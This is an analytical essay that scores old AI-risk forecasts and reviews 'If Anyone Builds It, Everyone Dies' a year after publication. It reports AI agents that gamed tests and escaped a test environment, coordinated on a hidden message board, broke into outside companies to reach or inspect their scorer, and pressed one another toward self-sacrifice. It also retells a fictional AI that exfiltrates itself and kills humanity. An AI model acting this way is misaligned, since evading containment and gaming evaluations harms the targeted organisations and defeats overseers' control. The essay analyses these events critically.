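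The code figure is weaker evidence of agency than it looks, because a person may still review the code before merging it, as Karnofsky would have wanted. The length of the tasks is better evidence, since nobody approves each step of a job that would take a person two working days. But Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention.

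The table applies each claim to the most capable AI of the day. Karnofsky's claims are strictly about AGI, and if they were read that way, the verdict on all of them would be "not yet testable".

| Commitment | Type | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: AI works as a tool by default | Conditional | Borne out | Borne out | Contradicted for software work |
| Karnofsky: people let AI act only when very confident that it is safe | Conditional | Contradicted for hobbyists | Contradicted for hobbyists | Contradicted |
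| Yudkowsky: people stop approving steps that an AI does well | Conditional | Not yet testable | Borne out in part | Borne out for software work |
| Branwen: people turn tools into agents because agents are more useful | Categorical | Contradicted so far | Contradicted so far | Borne out for software work |
| Branwen: agents learn better than tools | Conditional | Contradicted so far | Borne out in part | Borne out in part |
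| Drexler: advanced AI develops as a collection of services | Categorical | Borne out in part | Borne out in part | Borne out in part |
| Drexler: an all-purpose agent would add little to such services | Conditional | Not yet testable | Not yet testable | Not yet testable |

The second row changes in 2026 because of that year's agent incidents, covered in the next section, in which leading companies let agents act before being able to keep them reliably within bounds. Yudkowsky gets little credit for the forecast in his row, since much software already worked that way in 2012. A defender could also always save his claim by saying that wherever people remain involved, the AI must not be good enough yet.

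Branwen's claim about learning was partly right. Developers first train the leading systems to predict enormous amounts of text, as the critic of his essay expected, but the reinforcement learning that follows has become much more important since 2024. Drexler was right that AI would speed up AI research while people went on guiding it. He was less accurate about specialisation, because one general model now supplies many of the services.

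The evidence from early 2023 therefore favours Karnofsky and the evidence from late 2026 favours Branwen, but the later evidence is more informative. Karnofsky's "default" gives a probability of 0.75 that the companies building the most capable AI use it mainly as a tool, whether the date is early 2023, early 2025 or late 2026. Branwen gave no timetable, so someone who accepted his essay might have put that probability at 0.7 for the first date, 0.55 for the second and 0.45 for the third.

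- In early 2023 tools were ahead, and the likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.7 = 1.1 for Karnofsky.
- In early 2025 tools were still ahead, and the ratio is 0.75 / 0.55 = 1.4 for Karnofsky.
- In late 2026 agents are ahead, and the ratio is 0.55 / 0.25 = 2.2 for Branwen.

Karnofsky's success in 2023 gives him very little advantage over Branwen, who had never said that agents would come first. The reading on which Karnofsky expected gradual automation also weakens the 2026 result. If agents have an even chance by then under that reading, and each reading keeps its weight of 0.5, his probability for agents rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The question favours Branwen because it concerns software companies, where agents have gone furthest. A scorer who considered the general public instead might find that tools are still ahead.

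### Claims of victory since 2022

West posted his question in April 2023, partly in response to people on Twitter who said Yudkowsky's bad predictions made him untrustworthy. Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong and was tempted to call it a draw. But when he reread Karnofsky, he found a narrow argument that AI needn't be an agent, which seemed to have predicted the world of 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the same thread that the default path now clearly led to the kind of agent MIRI had worried about. Under the LessWrong copy of West's question, a commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen's prediction "seems to be winning out in the end".

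These people were all looking at the same chatbots, but Addison was scoring what existed, while Kokotajlo and the LessWrong commenter were scoring what they expected to come next. Their expectations turned out to be largely right about software, but in April 2023 they were new forecasts and couldn't confirm an old one. Branwen had done something similar around the end of 2021, before any of these chatbots, when he wrote that his rebuttal of Karnofsky still basically stood and cited military drones, which governments had promised never to make fully autonomous.

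Another reader told West that Karnofsky's beliefs on the subject had changed a lot since 2012. This doesn't alter what he claimed in the old text, just as disowning his early forecasts didn't alter what Yudkowsky had claimed in them.

In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, published in 2023, Drexler wrote that his abstract model "fits today's reality quite well", but admitted that language models were far from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique from about the same time, argues that he had overlooked foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The critic had come away from Drexler's report expecting a separate model for each job, though Drexler may not have intended this. The critique also credits him with expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge system.

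A commenter answered that it was "totally backwards" to give Drexler's model more forecasting points than Yudkowsky, because an AI that took over the world would look more like a single agent than like an ecosystem of services. The commenter was awarding points for an event that hasn't happened.

Choosing the date after the fact can give a text undeserved credit, just as choosing the reading can. Suppose the baseline probability that tools are ahead is 0.5 at each of three dates, the results are independent, and a worthless text assigns tools 0.75. At each date, the text's likelihood ratio against the baseline is 1.5 if tools are ahead and 0.5 if they aren't, so it averages 1. A defender who reports only the best date reports 1.5 unless agents lead at all three, which has a probability of one in eight. The average reported ratio is then 7/8 × 1.5 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 1.375. For a critic who reports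 only the worst date, the average is 0.625. In practice, results a year or two apart usually agree, so the distortion is smaller, but it grows with the number of dates to choose from.

### Fixing the date in advance

The simplest rule for a text that gives no date for its forecast is to score it on every fifth anniversary of its publication, so that the scorer cannot choose the date. But this rule can make two opposed forecasts both look right, because their anniversaries fall in different years. Karnofsky's post appeared in May 2012, so its most recent such anniversary was in May 2022, when the leading systems were tools and his forecast looked right. Branwen's essay appeared in 2016, so its most recent one falls in 2026, when agents are ahead in software and his forecast looks right.

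Rivals who disagree about the same question therefore need to be scored on the same dates, but the scorer still has to decide whose publication to count from. Counting from Karnofsky's makes 2022 the latest date, which favours him. Counting from Branwen's makes it 2026, which favours Branwen. Counting from Drexler's, the last to be published, makes it January 2024, which favours Karnofsky again. Five years is too long an interval for a field that changed so much between early 2025 and May 2026.

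A better rule has four parts:

1. If the author gave a deadline, use it.
2. If the claim is conditional, write down in advance what would show that the condition has been met, and don't score before then.
3. Otherwise score all the rivals on the last day of every year after the latest of their texts, and publish the whole series.
4. Take the final verdict from a date that somebody proposed before the outcome was known, if there is one.

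On the question about the leading companies, the yearly series starts in December 2019, and tools are ahead at the end of every year through 2024. The end of 2025 is hard to call because it falls in the middle of the rise in Anthropic's figures. The 2026 entry isn't due until December, but agents will almost certainly be ahead. Showing the whole series keeps readers from mistaking either end of it for the result.

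The fourth part also has a date. In April 2023, Kokotajlo wrote that he would count himself very wrong if, in five more years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went along, and this was not the result of people coordinating to slow down agents. He chose April 2028 while chatbots dominated, so the success of agents can't have influenced him.

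Kokotajlo's date is more useful than his test, which is lenient to him. He loses only if all four conditions hold, and the second has already failed, so he is almost certain to win. A fairer question for April 2028 is whether the companies with the most capable AI let it take most of its actions without a person approving each one. If they do, the verdict should go to Branwen, and otherwise to Karnofsky. Kokotajlo's last condition is worth keeping, however. If AI systems were still mostly tools because governments or companies had held agents back for safety, as some companies did for a while in 2026, that wouldn't show that tools were more useful, and the verdict should be "not yet testable".

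The second part of the rule covers Karnofsky's strict claim and takes its condition from his emails. In June 2011 Tallinn proposed that they treat the imagined system as one that could do every intellectual task, including programming itself, better than the best human teams, and Karnofsky went on arguing without objecting. Since his forecast was about the first AGI, the scorer should look at what its makers first do with it. They would already be used to running agents, which makes them less likely to use it as a tool, but the claim can't be scored until they have built it.

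## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its authors' review a year later

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book presents to general readers the case they had been making at MIRI for years, and the blogger Scott Alexander thought it took them to "new heights of unambivalence". Within a year, AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's servers, and some journalists were writing that the warnings had come true. The break-in can't have confirmed the book's main claim, which is about a kind of machine that nobody has built, but it could have confirmed something the authors implied about weaker machines.

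### The claim in the title

The book's thesis is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI that outthinks people across the board, "using anything remotely like current techniques", then everyone on Earth will die. The prediction therefore applies only if the AI is superintelligent and its makers built it in roughly today's way, by training a neural network whose inner workings they don't understand. The words "anything remotely like" make the claim bolder, because a superintelligence that left people alive would contradict it even if its design differed a good deal from today's.

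If we use Kent's chart as the default, that "will" means 93 per cent. Soares has since sounded a little less sure. In September 2026, he called extinction "the most likely outcome" of building such a machine in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, he compared the book's title to saying that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but sensible passengers would stop it before arguing about the odds.

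He made these remarks a year after publication, but nobody knows yet what a superintelligence would do, so they still count as contemporaneous evidence for the main claim. They fit a probability of about 0.85 better than 0.93. But for anything the book implied about the agents of 2026, they are later testimony.

The introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates easy calls about the future from hard ones. For example, someone can be sure that a leading chess program will beat an amateur without foreseeing a single move. The authors thought the final outcome was an easy call. They thought the timing of superhuman AI and exactly how it would win were hard calls, and they didn't claim to predict either.

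Soares has since been more specific. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* confirms that he meant extinction caused by AI. This claim has a deadline and isn't conditional on anyone building a superintelligence, so it implies a forecast that the book left out, of how likely engineers are to build one. If a superintelligence would kill everyone with probability 0.85, an overall chance above 0.5 means that he gives at least 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.59 to somebody building one within the decade.

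Soares told Exame that if he is right, there will be no survivors. People alive in 2036 could therefore find his forecast contradicted, but nobody could ever confirm it. The authors can earn credit only for what they implied about earlier machines that are too weak to kill everyone.

### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book is a fictional story about a company called Galvanic, which has its new AI, Sable, spend a night on famous unsolved mathematics problems with an enormous amount of computing power. Many copies of Sable work together and reason in a form that people can't read. Sable comes to see its makers as an obstacle to what it wants. It smuggles a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a disease, and eventually everyone dies.

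Some events in a story like this are forecasts and others are incidental. One way to tell them apart is to change an event and see whether the author's argument still holds. Sable could have spent its night on chemistry, and the company and the disease could have been different, without anything else in the book needing to change. But if Sable had wanted what Galvanic wanted, the story would contradict the first part of the book, where the authors argue that training doesn't reliably give a machine the aims its makers intend. Sable's disobedience is therefore a forecast, but one the authors had already stated outside the story.

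A story's incidental details also become forecasts if the author says that things will happen this way. Yudkowsky and Soares instead said that their story was only an example and that nobody can know for sure. Alexander noted these caveats when he reviewed the book before its release, and he called its middle part a "sci-fi story". He couldn't have known which details would later look good or bad, so his description is strong evidence that the authors weren't predicting them.

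The caveats matter because a detailed story is improbable even when each step is likely. If ten independent events each have a probability of 0.7, the chance that all ten happen is about 0.03. An author could think each step likely and still be nearly sure that the whole story won't come true, so its failure to come true is very weak evidence that the author was wrong.

Admirers can make the reverse mistake by counting hits. Suppose the ten events are invented and each has a 0.2 chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, and on average two will, so a reader who looks for a match will usually find one.

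Some details of the book's Sable story resemble later events. In July 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #178*, reported that Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. The OpenAI agents, like Sable, worked in large numbers and escaped during an internal run. But Sable's makers can't read its thoughts, whereas the OpenAI agents wrote to one another largely in English and left tens of thousands of messages behind. These similarities and differences shouldn't raise or lower the authors' score, because they had offered Sable's details as examples.

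### Reviews before the incidents

Reviewers in 2025 said the book was about superhuman machines. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gave its central claim as follows: the big AI companies are trying to build something smarter than people at everything, and life on Earth will end if they succeed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about a draft before publication, in a piece also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised Yudkowsky's warning as that an AI might soon exceed human abilities and kill everyone in pursuit of "whatever strange goal it ended up with". Only the part of that warning about a strange goal could be tested on a weaker machine.

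The more critical reviewers were also judging the book's main claim. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treated it as an open question. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In Garfinkel's version, the destruction was only probable. But Shariatmadari added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that everyone has a motive to disbelieve this particular doomsayer. Both points are fair, though a failed forecast does lower confidence in the next one.

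What the book implied about weaker machines has to come from its argument. Three commitments are fairly clear:

- An AI that has learned to solve hard problems will also find ways round obstacles that its makers put in front of it.
- Its aims will differ from the ones its makers wanted it to have.
- People will play down the warning signs. According to the authors, history is full of catastrophic risks "being minimised and ignored", and they cite leaded petrol and Chernobyl.

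The first of these wasn't a bold forecast in September 2025, because it described something that had already happened. The authors recount a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to extract a secret file from a server that was down because of a mistake by the testers. The model found another weakness in the test system, started the server and retrieved the file. An informed sceptic would have known about this test and expected more cases like it.

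The second was also partly known already, since researchers had often caught models cheating on programming tests. Shariatmadari answered the third with false alarms, such as Malthus's population catastrophe and the Y2K computer bug. But the authors' point requires only that people tend to dismiss the warnings that come true, which is possible even if most warnings are false.

### Agents that left their tests

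In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a cyberattack on its servers. OpenAI then found that the attackers were its own agents, which should have been confined to a closed test environment. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined a limited set of OpenAI's records over six days and published their findings on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents that were not meant to communicate had exchanged over 70,000 messages on a hidden board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

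CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* adds that OpenAI had given some agents impossible tasks, and that they used the board to look for ways to cheat. Agents also attacked OpenAI's internal networks, but outside the period that METR could examine. Researchers found about 18,000 more agent messages, the earliest from May, on an obscure German wiki.

Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also entered outside systems during tests. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* counts four companies attacked by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. Some cases are still in dispute. Researchers say OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used library of code. OpenAI confirms its agents were there but calls what they did "benign".

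The agents' motive matters for scoring the book. In July Mowshowitz wrote that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR later judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their scoring program worked. On either account, they did something that nobody had asked for and that OpenAI had tried to prevent, in order to do well on a test. This repeats the o1 episode on a much larger scale and supports the first commitment.

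It supports the second less clearly. OpenAI wanted honest work on the test, and the agents did have different aims. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted a machine that cares about things only loosely connected to its training, and an interest in the scorer is close to what the training rewarded.

The agents' attachment to what they called the "collective" is the closest they came to showing a strange aim. CBS News reports that some agents pressed others to accept "permadeath" for its sake, even if the others then failed their own tasks. Getting a high score didn't require that much loyalty. However, the agents learned to write from human text, which includes a great deal about cults and revolutions, so they may have been imitating such groups without having any lasting aim.

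### "One Year Closer"

Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the book on its first anniversary, 16 September 2026, in a LessWrong post subtitled "One Year Closer". They promise a recap of the year, a look at how the book has aged and some thoughts on what to do next. They timed the post to the anniversary rather than to the news, but they still chose which of the year's events to recall after seeing what had happened.

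| Event in the authors' recap | What the 2025 book contained | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents such as Claude Code began to automate software tasks that take hours | No timetable, and the trend was already visible | None |
| By March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state | Sable's abilities, in the story | None |
| Agents reached the internet in May and attacked other companies in July | The argument that trained machines get round obstacles, with o1 as an example | Some |
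| Successive groups of agents cooperated, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves | Sable's cooperating copies, in the story | None |
| OpenAI was slow to reveal how serious the attack was | The history of risks that people minimised | A little |

On the last row, Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI came "kinda-sorta clean" only at the end of July, and that things turned out in August to be much worse. A cynic with no opinion about AI would also have expected a company to be slow to admit a break-in, so the forecast deserves little credit.

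Some evidence from the same year points the other way. CBS News quotes OpenAI as saying it had delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards, and mentions an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for a slowdown. Kraus's review opens with an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called it "obvious" that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". It's debatable whether a few weeks' delay counts as trying hard, but companies and their staff didn't entirely ignore the warnings.

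### Did the summer prove them right?

The Nation treats the incidents as settling the argument. Its writer compares them to cockroaches, because nobody ever has just one, and complains that many progressive critics of AI dismissed them. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher behind the independent report, who wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". But he concedes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, which is what the book's thesis is about.

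In July, Mowshowitz made the more careful claim that the training methods had led to misalignment "of exactly the type LessWrong has been worried about for a long time". He meant models that complete a task by means they know the user would not want. People on LessWrong had worried about that, but so had many others by 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares differ in also worrying that the problem becomes fatal once the machine is clever enough.

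A columnist for the Indian newspaper DT Next was more open about a change of mind. The columnist met Soares in May 2026 but didn't write about his argument because it seemed "at best, premature". After the attack the columnist went back to Soares, who called it "GPT's first felony". The columnist's first judgment is useful evidence of what a well-informed outsider thought two months before the news. So is a podcast page from that spring, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, which reported that people had moved on from the subject to using AI for work and birthday parties. Neither source includes an estimate of how likely a break-in was, but they suggest that few people outside the field expected one.

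The baseline probability of a serious break-in by September 2026 was therefore perhaps 0.25. The book's argument implied a higher probability, but it is unclear whether the book predicted anything so specific about weak machines so soon. If a reading on which it did gets a weight of 0.4 and a probability of 0.6, and a reading on which it made no prediction gets the remaining weight and the baseline probability, the text's probability is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.39. The likelihood ratio is then 0.39 / 0.25, or about 1.6, which is modest evidence in the book's favor. With a baseline of 0.4, the ratio would be only 1.2.

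Even that credit goes mostly to the authors' account of training. Many people accept that account but reject the extinction claim because they think engineers will fix the problem in time. Suppose the incidents had a 39 per cent chance of happening if the extinction claim is right and a 30 per cent chance if it is wrong. A reader who had given the claim a 20 per cent chance should then raise it to about 25 per cent.

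Yudkowsky and Soares could also have explained a summer without AI misbehaviour. Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe "because, if they tried to destroy humanity, they would fail". On this view, a weak machine's good behaviour isn't reassuring, as in Yudkowsky's story about smiles. If so, its bad behaviour can't strongly confirm their view either, as with the shutdown tests.

### The sceptics' commitments

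The same test applies to people who thought the danger was imaginary. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, whom The Nation quotes, wrote that talk of AI doom "serves to suggest that the software is powerful, even magically so". As a claim about why companies talk this way, this isn't a forecast. But it also suggests that the software *isn't* very powerful, which is hard to reconcile with a coordinated intrusion by hundreds of agents. The computer scientist Cal Newport's charge of "doom trolling", meaning that companies frighten people to impress investors, has similar limits as a forecast. The Nation replies that outside investigators exposed many of the facts, and that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026.

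In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at every generation of GPT since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. If Alexander is right, Pinker made a series of failed implicit forecasts. But Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, so his account is open to the same objection as Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's errors. It also does not answer Pinker's separate argument that any intelligence is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

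Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, makes a related objection in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He was criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which an AI kills everyone in 2030. He argues that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and a few vague paragraphs on the killing. He also argues that a machine civilisation needs material that takes a long time to move, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. He thinks one can be certain of losing to a better player without knowing how in chess, but not in the physical world.

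This objection challenges the division between easy and hard calls. If Kaveh is right, Yudkowsky and Soares can't be confident of the ending while knowing nothing about the route, and the story of Sable must at least show one physically possible route, which is more than its caveats suggest it needs to do. The incidents of 2026 don't help settle this, because agents broke into computers, and Kaveh's complaint is that people extrapolate from hacking computers to the physical world.

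Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, forecasts the opposite of the book in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that other AIs could help people fight back if it didn't. He thinks people misusing AI are the greater danger. His first claim depends on almost the same condition as the book's, so the arrival of a superintelligence would test both, and today's agents can test neither. Exame reports a blunter forecast from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity.

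### The score after a year

| Commitment in the 2025 book | Widely expected in 2025? | Verdict, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI trained on hard problems will get round its makers' obstacles | Yes | Borne out |
| Such agents will break into outside organisations within a year (weight 0.4) | No | Borne out |
| An AI's aims will differ from the ones its makers wanted | Yes, as far as cheating goes | Borne out for cheating, unclear for stranger aims |
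| People will play down the warning signs | Yes | Borne out in part |
| The particular events of the Sable story | No | Silent |
| A superintelligence built with today's methods will kill everyone | No | Not yet testable |

The last row may soon become testable. In November 2026 Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saw a "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027, though he thought it less likely than not. He also worried about how people will score such warnings if 2027 passes quietly. *AI #194* compares the forecasters to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in the 2016 election when others were 99 per cent sure that Hillary Clinton would win. Mowshowitz argues that a Clinton victory should have reduced Silver's credibility only a little.

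In his final forecast, Silver gave Trump about a 29 per cent chance of winning. If Clinton had won, Silver's likelihood ratio against the confident forecasters would have been 0.71 / 0.99 = 0.72, a small loss. Since Trump won, it was 0.29 / 0.01 = 29.

The same calculation gives a harsher result for Soares's ten-year forecast, which puts humanity's chance of surviving until October 2036 below even. If people are still here then, his ratio against someone who was 99 per cent sure of survival will be at most about 0.5, so the odds on his forecast relative to that person's will have fallen by about half or more. This would hold even if governments had halted the training of general-purpose AI, as he wants, because his figure already allowed for that possibility. The book's own claim, though, would still be rated "not yet testable" in that case.
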